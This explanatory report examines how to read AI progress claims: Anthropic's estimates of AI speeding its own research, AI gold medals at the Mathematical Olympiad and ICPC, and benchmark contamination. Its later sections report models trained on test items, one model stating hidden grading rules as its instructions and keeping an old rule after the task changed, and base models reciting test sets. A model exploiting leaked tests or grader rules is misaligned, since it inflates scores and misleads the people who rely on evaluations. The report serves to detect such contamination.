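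Greenblatt also takes a further step, which Kwa leaves out. Models improve partly because researchers find better methods and partly because companies use more computing power to train them. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to better methods and one third to larger training runs. AI assistance speeds up only the first part, so:

pace of overall progress = (2/3 × R&D speedup) + 1/3

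An R&D speedup of 1.77 therefore makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. Doubling overall progress takes an R&D speedup of 2.5, which requires an uplift of about 5.3. Kwa needed an uplift of only 3.5 because he applied Anthropic's threshold of a doubling to R&D speedup. The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy concerns the overall pace of AI progress, so 5.3 is the better comparison.

Neither formula includes the growth in computing power that would have happened without AI assistance. Kwa expects this growth to matter a great deal. Computing power was tripling every year, which multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year (3^0.45). If it grew 8-fold in two years while the uplift reached 3.5, research would go about 5 times as fast, but AI assistance would account for only a factor of 2. Both formulas describe the immediate effect of more effort and ignore that each new improvement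 tends to be harder to find than the last, which would slow progress.

### The dispute over the fourfold gain

Greenblatt developed these figures to question the estimate of 4 times the output from Anthropic's staff poll. He takes a fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would be equally productive if it lost all AI assistance but every technical employee did everything 4 times as fast, including meetings and thinking. He calls this speedup serial labour acceleration. It would help more than having four times as many employees, because a larger staff has to coordinate and many tasks can't be divided.

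In April 2026, Greenblatt thought a fourfold gain on that definition was very unlikely. He guessed, with low confidence, that the gain was about 1.55-fold, or 1.75-fold for research engineering alone. Kwa's formula with β at 0.5 also gives 1.55 if useful code has risen 2.4-fold, which is close to Rush's estimate of the real increase.

A true fourfold gain would raise the R&D speedup to about 2.15 and make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt said that believing this would drastically shorten his forecasts. He would expect AI to fully automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of 4, mostly because models would already be much closer to that point than he had thought. He therefore objected to Anthropic publishing the number without including the survey question or explaining how seriously the company took it.

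Anthropic drew a much milder conclusion from the same poll. Its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview (the safety and capability report that accompanies a model) says the observed 4x uplift makes overall progress less than 2x as fast. It estimates that doubling the speed of progress this way would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about 40x. If the speed of progress rises with a constant power of uplift, and a 40x uplift doubles it, then a 4x uplift makes progress about 1.3x as fast, compared with 1.75x from Greenblatt's figures.

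Greenblatt and Anthropic also disagree about what a 40-fold gain would do. By Greenblatt's formula, it would make overall progress more than 5 times as fast, although he trusts the formula only for gains below about 30-fold. He estimates that doubling the speed of progress would take a gain of about 5-fold, and understands that the forecasting group AI Futures Project would say about 8-fold. Anthropic has not published the calculation behind its answer. Greenblatt suggested that the company might be treating the survey as a rough measure of enthusiasm, so that a reported 40-fold gain could correspond to a much smaller real one. Anthropic's claim would then be reasonable, but the reported 4-fold gain would be weak evidence of researcher uplift.

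The April card gives a reason to expect a gap between how fast staff feel research is advancing and how fast it actually is. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff reported several times that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found a real contribution that was smaller than it first appeared, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic investigated only positive claims, so this check could not have found contributions that staff had underestimated.

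A reader who replied to Redwood Research raised a problem with Greenblatt's definition too. People who worked 4 times as fast without AI would not do the same work as people with AI, because writing code by hand would still be slow compared with other tasks. To answer, staff would have to imagine a different set of projects, which makes the exact question harder than the vague one.

### How 80%, 8 times, 4 times and under 2 times fit together

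Suppose a researcher used to spend half their time coding and merged 100 lines a week. They now merge 800 lines a week, of which AI writes 640 (80%). After correcting for wordiness, the 800 lines are equivalent to about 437 of the old ones, which gives an uplift of 2.1. If AI also makes the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift is 2.4. In a survey, the researcher reports an uplift of 4 because they think mainly of the tasks they did with AI.

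| Quantity | Anthropic's figure | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written share of merged lines | More than 80% (May 2026) | 80% |
| Merged lines per person | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | 8 times |
| Output as staff estimate it | About 4 times (March 2026) | 4 times |
| Researcher uplift | None published | 2.4 times |
| R&D speedup | None published | 1.6 times |
| Pace of overall progress | Under 2 times (April 2026) | 1.4 times |

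All of Anthropic's figures could therefore be accurate at about the same time. This would be possible even if staff had judged their gain perfectly, because on Greenblatt's figures an uplift of 4 makes overall progress 1.75 times as fast. The 80% share does not affect the estimate. If the share were the same but the amount of code had not grown, Kwa's formula would give no uplift from coding.

### Anthropic's estimates from April to November 2026

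"Under 2 times" is an upper limit, so it could mean almost no speedup or a speedup of 1.99 times. That ambiguity mattered more as the year went on. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. The public version of its August risk report described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic also wrote a less definite private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. A reader who saw only the public wording, "less than two", could reasonably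 have guessed 1.3, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In April, Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview exceeded the best human performance on all of its automated research tasks. The company could therefore no longer use one way of ruling out a large speedup, which was to show that a model fell short on these tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company was less confident in its August assessment because the tests no longer registered improvements.

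Anthropic's public statements changed quickly in November, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes three of them. The amended prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing first said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that the model did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". A further amendment to the prospectus on 10 November said that Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold.

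The last two statements are compatible because the one in the system card is about a single model, while the one in the prospectus is about the company's rate of progress and its expectations for future models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. The November determination is therefore partly a forecast, and Anthropic did not claim to have observed a doubling from its current models.

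### Running the calculation backwards

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic, took METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled and asked how much faster researchers must be working if AI caused the whole doubling. Better methods are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra assumed that labour and computing power matter equally for finding better methods, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. Researchers would then have to work about 4 to 9 times as fast, the square of 2 to 3.

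Doubling the pace at the start would take an uplift in that range. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need a growing uplift to keep the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift needed after several months might be about 10, though it could be much higher or lower. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

The answer is much lower if AI caused only about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed. The pace without AI would then have been 1.2 times the old one, and AI would have multiplied that by 1.67. Greenblatt's figures give an R&D speedup of 2 and an uplift of 3.5, before accounting for improvements becoming harder to find.

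An uplift of 3.5 in the autumn would be a believable rise from the 2 to 3 that Kwa's method gives for the spring. An uplift of 10 would mean either researchers had sped up enormously within a few months or the earlier estimates were far too low. Cotra's result is also not separate evidence that progress has doubled, because Cotra assumed the doubling from the start.

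## Establish what a competition result records

Estimates of research speed depend on data that only the companies have. Outsiders can check contest results more easily, because people outside the company write the problems and often mark the answers. But two companies can announce a gold medal after running quite different tests.

### How the main contests work

| Contest | Who competes | Task | Scoring |
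|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | School students, individually | Six problems in two sessions of 4.5 hours, with full proofs | Up to 7 points per problem, 42 in total |
| American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) | Strong school students, individually | 15 questions in three hours; each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 | 1 point per right answer; nobody reads the working |
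| International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) | School students, individually | Six programming problems in two sessions of five hours | Up to 100 points per problem, with partial credit for programs that handle only easier cases |
| International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) finals | Teams of three university students sharing one computer | About a dozen programming problems in five hours | Number of problems solved; faster teams win ties |
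| Codeforces | Anyone, online | Regular programming contests of a few hours | Rank in each contest moves a person's rating up or down |

In the programming contests, a computer runs each program on hidden test data, so nobody has to judge it. Mathematical Olympiad markers read an argument and decide whether every step follows, and they give little for partial progress. In the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for the United States in 2026, 26 of the team's 36 marks were 7s and five were 0 or 1.

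### Ratings for models that never competed

Codeforces ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one contestant beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

On Codeforces, a contestant rated 400 points above another should finish ahead about 91% of the time. After each contest, the site compares contestants' ranks with the ranks expected from their ratings and adjusts the ratings.

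A developer can use the same formula to rate a model that never took part. The model attempts the problems from a past contest, and the developer works out where its score would have placed it and which rating predicts that place. Suppose the model would have come 11th against 100 contestants who were all rated 1,500. Ten of the 100 would have beaten it, so the formula treats each as having about a 10% chance of beating it and gives the model a rating of about 1,880. But Codeforces rewards speed and penalises wrong submissions, so the developer also has to decide what solving time to assign the model on each problem and how many tries to allow.

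A cruder method uses the difficulty ratings that Codeforces gives its problems. A contestant has roughly an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own, so a pass rate on problems of known difficulty implies a rating. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (Jha and Jha, 2026) reports pass rates that show how unstable the implied rating can be. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 91.4% of problems rated 800 to 1,400, 70.5% of those rated 1,401 to 1,900, and 28.6% of harder problems, rated up to 3,500. If the typical problem is in the middle of each range, these pass rates imply ratings of about 1,510, 1,800 and 2,540. If the hard problems averaged 2,200, the last figure falls to about 2,040, which is still well above the other two. A developer who tested the model only on hard problems would announce a much higher rating than one who used easy problems.

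The test setup can also raise or lower an inferred rating. Jha and Jha ran each program on at most three public test cases, so they may have accepted programs that would fail Codeforces's hidden tests. They also limited each response to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), so the model could reason only briefly.

### Right answers without proofs

A model can find the right answer without being able to show why it is right. Problem 6 of the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. The obvious arrangement uses 4,048 tiles, but the minimum is 2,112. An answer-only contest would give full credit to someone who might have reached 2,112 by solving small grids and spotting a pattern. MathArena, an academic project that tests models on new contests, gave 1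 point out of 7 for an arrangement with 2,112 tiles. The other six points required a proof that no arrangement uses fewer.

In spring 2025, MathArena had people grade models' full proofs on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has the same format as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models that did well on the AIME, which asks only for final answers, did badly on these proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and the other models each earned less than 5%.

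That result is now out of date. By the summer of 2025, the best general-purpose models could solve two of the six problems, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* reports that SU-01, a fairly small model, scored 15 out of 42 on the 2026 USA olympiad when it answered directly and 35 when it used more computation during the test.

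However, models with similar scores on answer-only tests can differ greatly in how well they write proofs. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* also compares SU-01 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model of similar size. Qwen did slightly better on short-answer tests, but on a benchmark of Olympiad proofs it scored 23.1% and SU-01 scored 57.6%. The short-answer scores would have been almost no help in choosing between them for work that needs sound arguments.

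### What a proof assistant settles

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, such as Lean, and accepts them only if every step follows from the ones before. The mathematician Emily Riehl argues in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that people should demand this kind of check wherever mathematical accuracy matters, because a language model's argument can sound logical without being a proof.

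Once a proof assistant accepts a proof, readers don't need to trust a human marker's patience or goodwill, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Problem 3 of the 2025 Olympiad concerns functions on the positive whole numbers. If a translator also lets the functions take the value zero, even a correct formal proof solves a different problem. Problems that ask for a number need extra care. Problem 3 asks for the smallest constant with a certain property, and a carelessly written formal version might accept "the smallest constant with that property" as the answer, without requiring its value.

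Formal checking also doesn't measure how long a system took or how much people helped. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points at the Mathematical Olympiad, but experts first translated the problems into formal languages, and the systems needed two to three days. In 2025, the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the six problems, and ByteDance's system solved four. Formal checking gives no partial credit, so a proof with one small gap fails, even though an Olympiad marker might give it 6 out of 7.

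### Seven questions for a contest result

Most of the differences between contest results come out in the answers to seven questions:

- Did the organisers accept the system as an entry, or did the company run its own test?
- Did the system work within the contestants' time limit?
- Who marked the answers?
- Did the markers require a proof, or only a final answer?
- Did the system write in ordinary language or a formal one?
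- Has the company published the solutions?
- Is the system a general model, or did its developers build it for contests?

Most of the answers about the Mathematical Olympiad come from the companies themselves. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's 2025 run, and the forum thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces OpenAI's announcement. For 2026, GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* gives the conditions of entry. *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026) describes Huawei's system, and DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) describes the system from Xiaohongshu (RedNote).

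| | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | Huawei, 2026 | Xiaohongshu, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 35 | 35 | 42 | 42 |
| Entry | By arrangement with the IMO | Separate run | At the IMO's invitation | Submitted to the IMO |
| Time | Students' limit | Students' limit | A set limit, after the students' exam | A set limit, after the students' exam |
| Markers | IMO coordinators | Three former medallists | IMO | IMO |
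| System | Version of Gemini with extra training on proofs, a library of good solutions and general hints | Experimental model without tools or internet | Agent optimised for contests, with tools | Branch of a language model, in a test setup that used tools to check and improve proofs |

In 2025, the two companies published proofs written in ordinary language. Both systems solved Problems 1 to 5 and missed Problem 6.

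### What the IMO certified in 2025

The contest's own marking is unusually careful. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) describes the process. vEnhance is the pen name of Evan Chen, who coaches the United States team and marked Problem 3 that year. Before the exam, the markers, called coordinators, solve the problem and decide how many points each kind of progress will earn. Each country's leader then argues for the highest mark the student's work can honestly support, while the coordinators keep the marking consistent between countries.

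Luong and Lockhart say that coordinators graded Google's answers by the same criteria as the students', and they quote the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the 35 points. According to a note at the end of their post, the review did not cover the system, the process or the underlying model. Dolinar also told reporters that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025). The IMO therefore certified that the proofs were correct, but only the companies vouch for the time limit and the absence of human help.

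Some markers objected even to the phrase "officially graded". *IMO 2025* (2025), written by one of them, calls such claims "misrepresentations at best", since consulting a couple of individual coordinators is very different from going through the whole marking process. Another reported in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* that company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to assess proofs on the spot. The IMO also had no formal rules for AI entries that year. Dolinar's public confirmation is good evidence that the organisation stood behind Google's score, but it doesn't show that Google's proofs went through every stage that a student's would.

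OpenAI's score has less institutional support. Three former medallists marked each proof independently and all had to agree, but they did not have the official marking schemes, which are confidential. In Myers and Buzzard (2025), an online discussion held shortly before the contest, Joseph Myers argued that a fair comparison with students requires those schemes, and that companies should have arranged for coordinators to mark their proofs after the students'. Official marking could have reduced OpenAI's gold to silver, because its 35 points were the minimum for gold and vEnhance says the scheme for Problem 3 was harsh.

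Publishing the proofs makes up for much of this, because anyone with the training can read them, and several people did. A reader with olympiad experience, replying to the coordinator's account, checked both companies' answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected all of them to earn 7 points. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found no logical gap in either company's five solutions. The score of 35 is probably right for both, although the contest confirmed only Google's.

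### The perfect scores of 2026

By 2026 the companies had a clearer way to get official marks. They received the problems after the students had finished, had to submit within a time limit, and sent their proofs to the organisers for grading. Xiaohongshu says the rules prohibited human intervention. 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), an article that reads like a press release, quotes Dolinar as writing that "the solutions from HUAWEI have achieved a perfect score of 42 points". As in 2025, his statement describes the solutions but not how the system produced them.

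钟 calls Huawei's system the first AI agent with a perfect score, and Chen calls Xiaohongshu's the first AI model with one. Xiaohongshu's entry also used tools, so the distinction between an agent, which uses tools, and a model alone does not reconcile the two claims. According to DataNorth, the company built an internal test setup around a branch of its model, which generated proofs repeatedly and used tools to evaluate and improve them.

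The result depends on the test setup as well as the model, so a user who has the model without that setup should not expect the same score. Chen reports that dots-note-3.0 is the lightest model in its family, but the result does not establish that a small model can now solve a whole Olympiad by itself.

Informal tests that summer suggest perfect scores were no longer rare. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that each scored 42 points. Cline, which makes a coding agent, reports in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* that it gave several general models each problem and told them only to submit their strongest complete solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42. Two other AI models marked the proofs without being told which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements.

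Marks from AI models are weaker evidence than marks from the IMO, since AI markers may miss the same kinds of mistakes that AI contestants make. But these tests give better evidence about general models, because OpenAI built GPT-5.6 Sol for all kinds of work, while Huawei's result could have come from years of work on one contest.

### The programming finals of 2025

At the 2025 ICPC finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Breuer (2025), in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, adds that Google's system solved Problem C, which no university team solved. The best team must therefore have solved every problem except C, so Problem C accounts for the whole difference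 between its score and OpenAI's. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since two companies' systems solved it.

Marking is much less of an issue here than at the Mathematical Olympiad, because a program either passes the hidden tests or fails them. The comparison with the students is harder to interpret, because three people sharing one computer have to choose which problem to type up first, while an AI system can work on all 12 at once. The result is strong evidence that the system could solve every problem, but a lead of one problem is weak evidence of how it would compare with the same students if each had a computer.

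### Comparing a model with the students

Whether a contestant wins a medal depends on how the others scored. At the Mathematical Olympiad, about 8% of contestants receive gold and about half receive some medal, so the score needed for each medal changes with the difficulty of the problems. In 2025, 45 students scored 35 points, the same as the two AI systems, and five scored 42. In 2026, seven of the 666 contestants (about 1%) scored 42, as did Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's systems.

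IMO contestants must be under 20, and the regulations require them to have been in school recently. They are among the best in the world at their age, but many professional mathematicians know far more mathematics. "Better than nearly all contestants" is therefore a claim about gifted school students and contest problems, not about mathematicians in general.

A system that runs many lines of reasoning at once can also do far more work than a student within the same 4.5-hour limit. Students write by hand and have an average of 90 minutes per problem. Google's system explored several solutions in parallel, and Riehl compares the common practice of generating several solutions and picking the best to a group of students who work separately and then submit only their strongest answer. This makes the comparison with students unfair as a contest, but that matters less to someone who only wants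 to know whether the system can solve the problem, provided it can also recognise which of its solutions is right.

The problems themselves vary from year to year, so a higher score doesn't always mean a harder achievement. Chen rates their difficulty on a scale where 5 is very easy for an Olympiad and 50 is brutal. Epoch AI used these ratings to examine the 2025 results:

| 2025 problem | Difficulty | Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
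|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | 50 | Not solved |

Most Olympiads have two hard problems, but this one had only one, which was exceptionally hard. Only one other year since 2000 had five problems this easy. Chen, who usually counts himself lucky to solve a Problem 3 or 6 within the time limit, fully solved Problem 3 within about an hour of waking up. In 2024, AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 for difficulty. Google's score rose from 28 that year to 35 at this Olympiad, but the hardest problem it solved this time was rated 25.

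The 2025 exam had no problems with a difficulty rating between 25 and 50, so the newer system was not necessarily worse at hard problems. The two scores can't measure how much Google's systems improved. The 2025 system also read the official problems without translation and finished within hours instead of days, which is clearer evidence of progress.

### How much a medal proves

One reason to take these results seriously is that the problems were new to the students and to the models. New contests reduce the risk that a model has seen the answers, but don't remove it. To reach 35 points, a system had to find arguments several pages long and write them without a gap, which it could not do by recalling standard exercises. Each company's experimental model had one submission per problem, and all five proofs were complete. Epoch AI thought the 2025 results revealed little about new abilities,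 but still considered this reliability a real accomplishment. Computers can't automatically check proofs in ordinary language, so the models must have been able to tell fairly precisely whether an argument was valid.

Sceptics point out that Olympiad problems are a narrow kind of task. The organisers choose problems that have a known solution, need only school-level mathematics and can be solved in a few hours. A contestant knows that a short solution exists and never has to decide whether the question is worth asking. Riehl quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who recalled that when he arrived at university with an Olympiad gold medal, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there".

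A commenter on OpenAI's announcement made the related objection that doing well at the Olympiad does not require general intelligence, because specialised systems such as AlphaProof had already done so. OpenAI said it had reached its result through general-purpose methods rather than a narrow, task-specific one. The commenter replied that this could be true even if OpenAI had trained the model heavily on proofs, in which case the methods might not work in fields where correctness is harder to check.

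The 2026 results partly answer this objection. Several general models appear to solve entire Olympiads, so strong contest mathematics no longer requires a specialized system. The results don't show whether the skill carries over to problems without a known solution, because every contest problem has one. The contest also can't measure much further improvement, because several systems already score a perfect 42.

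## Check whether the model had seen the test

Contamination is a bigger risk for most other benchmarks than for contest problems, which are new when people and models first attempt them. Those benchmarks stay in use for years, and copies of their questions and answers end up on the websites where developers collect training data.

### Four ways a benchmark can affect training

Test material can enter at either stage of training. The first stage, pre-training, produces a base model, which continues any text it receives. Post-training then uses worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts.

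| What the model trains on | How it can enter pre-training | How it can enter post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test items | Web crawlers collect copies from code repositories, papers and forums | Developers build training sets from public collections that contain the test |
| Paraphrases and near-duplicates | Many people post the same standard problem in their own words | Developers use models to rewrite existing problems as new training examples |
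| Hidden grading rules | Crawlers collect the test files or reference solutions | The model practises on the benchmark's tasks and learns what the grader accepts |
| Similar material without test items | Developers add documents in the style of the benchmark | Developers write similar tasks or train the model on the benchmark's answer format |

The first three rows are forms of contamination, and the last is benchmark-targeted training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls training on test items "benchleaking" and benchmark-targeted training "benchmaxxing".

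Contamination can be accidental. The developers of the model Olmo 3 publish its training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reinforcement learning portion contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. The copies were there even though the Olmo team had filtered the data to remove test items and reported ZebraLogic scores. The team has since fixed the error.

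### What the usual checks can find

Developers mostly search the training data for long passages that also appear in the benchmark and remove any matches. OpenAI looked for 13 matching words in a row for GPT-3 and for 50 matching characters for GPT-4. This catches exact copies but not reworded problems. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on pairs consisting of a test item and a near-duplicate they had found in Olmo's training data. Together, the filters removed 10.87% of the pairs for Codeforces problems and 0.57% for MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. Outsiders can't run this check on most models because companies rarely publish their training data.

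Outsiders can sometimes measure a model's loss on the test instead. Loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token that actually comes next:

loss = −(1 ÷ number of tokens) × sum of log P(token, given the text before it)

Unusually low loss on a benchmark may mean that the model trained on it. Loss falls as the model gives the correct tokens higher probability, from 1.20 if every token gets 0.3 to 0.11 if every token gets 0.9. But formulaic text is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it, so the tester needs to compare the benchmark with similar text written after the training cutoff. Another check is to give the model the first half of a question and ask for the rest, though Qin and colleagues point out that the first half may contain enough information to guess the second.

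Another approach is to write a new version of the benchmark. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 school arithmetic problems that imitated the benchmark GSM8K. They matched the two sets on how often people solved the problems and how many steps the solutions needed. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, while many leading models scored about the same on both. The method depends on that matching, because harder new problems would lower the score even of a model that had never seen the original.

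Comparing a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff avoids the need to write new ones. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems with known publication dates, reports that a DeepSeek coding model did much worse on problems published from September 2023 onwards, around the time of the model's release. The later problems might have been harder. A second model with a later cutoff can help rule this out, since harder problems should lower its score at the same date too.

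The AIME has new questions every year, so it allows a similar comparison. MathArena reported strong signs that models had trained on the 2024 exam. But each year has only 30 questions across the exam's two versions, so a gap of 10 percentage points between years is three questions. A recent date also doesn't guarantee that a problem is new. Soon after the 2025 exam, people found close variants of some of its questions that had been online for years.

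### Scores on altered tasks

A tester can also change a familiar task and see whether the model adapts. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo did this in October 2026 with MaxxBench, which alters 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. They changed the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the solutions and tests to match.

DeepSWE was designed to prevent contamination. According to Epoch AI, its makers wrote the 113 tasks from scratch, and the solutions never entered the public projects. But outsiders can run the benchmark themselves, so developers can train on its tasks or similar ones.

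Qin and colleagues repeated the Los' comparison with two recent models, using the same test setup for the original and altered tasks. Pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds, fell from 83.8% to 68.0% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The altered tasks might simply be harder, because an unusual requirement is one more thing to get wrong, even for a model that has never seen the original task. If the changes would lower any model's score by 10 points, familiarity could explain only 5.8 points of Kimi's drop and 3.3 points of DeepSeek's. Added difficulty would also explain why the two drops are fairly similar, although both developers might have targeted the benchmark to a similar extent.

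Testing a model whose training ended before DeepSWE came out in May 2026 could help to settle this, because it cannot have trained on the tasks. A drop of 13 to 16 points would suggest that the altered versions are harder, while a drop of 2 points would suggest that the newer models were familiar with the tasks. Qin and colleagues' replication covers only the two recent models, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

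Even if familiarity caused the whole drop on the altered tasks, most of Kimi's improvement would remain. When DeepSWE launched, an earlier model in the same family, Kimi K2.6, scored 24% and the best model scored 70%, according to VentureBeat. The newer model's 68.0% on altered tasks is still far above 24%, though the tasks and test setups differ somewhat.

### Rules that the instructions never mentioned

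If an agent's output includes a grading rule that nobody gave it, that is more direct evidence of contamination than a lower score on altered tasks.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents tasks to complete through a computer's command line, and hidden tests check the results. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When they edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the newer model kept applying the old rule.

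Qin and colleagues repeated this experiment in two ways. They first let the models solve 63 tasks normally, and an AI judge looked for hidden rules that appeared in neither the instructions nor the output of the model's tools. It found candidates in 9 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 1 for Kimi K3. They then wrote the opening of the model's reasoning so that the model would continue by listing its instructions. This produced candidates in 34 of 66 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 for Kimi K3.

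One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact ranges that the hidden tests allow for all four voices, though the task gives none. The model might have guessed them from the conventional ranges in textbooks, which weakens the example. In another task, about beta radiation in food, the model considered an extra correction but rejected it as prohibited by its instructions. The task did not prohibit the correction, and the hidden test accepted the answer without it.

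Sensible guessing could explain some of the candidates, and the older model's 6 out of 66 may roughly indicate how many. Guessing cannot easily explain the result on Schaeffer and Räuker's edited task, because a model that was only guessing at reasonable requirements should have followed the new instruction. Exposure to the tests is therefore the best explanation for at least some of the cases, though nobody has measured how many points it added to Kimi's score.

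### Test questions that base models write out

Qin and colleagues found the clearest evidence of contamination in base models. People usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples followed by a new question. After answering, the model normally continues with more questions in the same format unless something stops it, because it is built to continue text. But some models continued with other questions from the same test set, which were nowhere in the input.

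One study tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks and let them keep writing after each answer. It counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer together. It ignored differences in spacing and capitalization but did not count paraphrases. For programming problems, the model had to reproduce the entire reference solution, so a different working program did not count.

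The table shows the share of items that leaked from four of the benchmarks. HumanEval contains short programming problems, OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
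| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 34.6% |

After answering one OpenBookQA question, ERNIE wrote 15 more in test-set order, and 14 of them matched the test exactly. On HumanEval, both ERNIE and MiMo reproduced a problem with its original typo, "examble". Coincidence cannot explain these matches. The outputs do not show whether the companies included the tests deliberately or collected copies by accident, but an ordinary text-overlap filter should have caught word-for-word copies.

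A model may have trained on a question without reproducing it under these conditions, so a result of 0% does not mean that the training data was clean. The method can also produce false positives. WinoGrande, another of the 20 benchmarks, consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model can produce the second sentence after seeing only the first. All four models matched between 12.6% and 14.4% of it, and Qin and colleagues do not treat those matches as leaks.

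### What the adjusted scores mean

To see how much the scores depended on these items, Qin and colleagues marked every matched item wrong and left the number of items unchanged:

adjusted score = correct answers on unmatched items ÷ all items

| Base model | Average score | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
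| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The calculation also counts the WinoGrande matches as wrong, which lowers each average by about 0.5 or 0.6 points. That is more than a third of the loss for DeepSeek and Hy3, but it doesn't change the order.

An adjusted score counts every leaked problem as a failure. If the matching found all the leaks, the score is a lower bound on what the model would have scored without them, not an estimate of what it can do. For example, 158 of HumanEval's 164 problems had leaked to ERNIE, so its adjusted score could be at most 6 out of 164, or 3.66%, which is exactly what it scored. It is very unlikely that ERNIE would have failed all 158 if it had never seen them, because they are short exercises that most current models solve.

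The published numbers also show how ERNIE did on the items that it did not leak:

| Benchmark | Original score | Adjusted score | Score on unmatched items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.66% | 100% (6 problems) |
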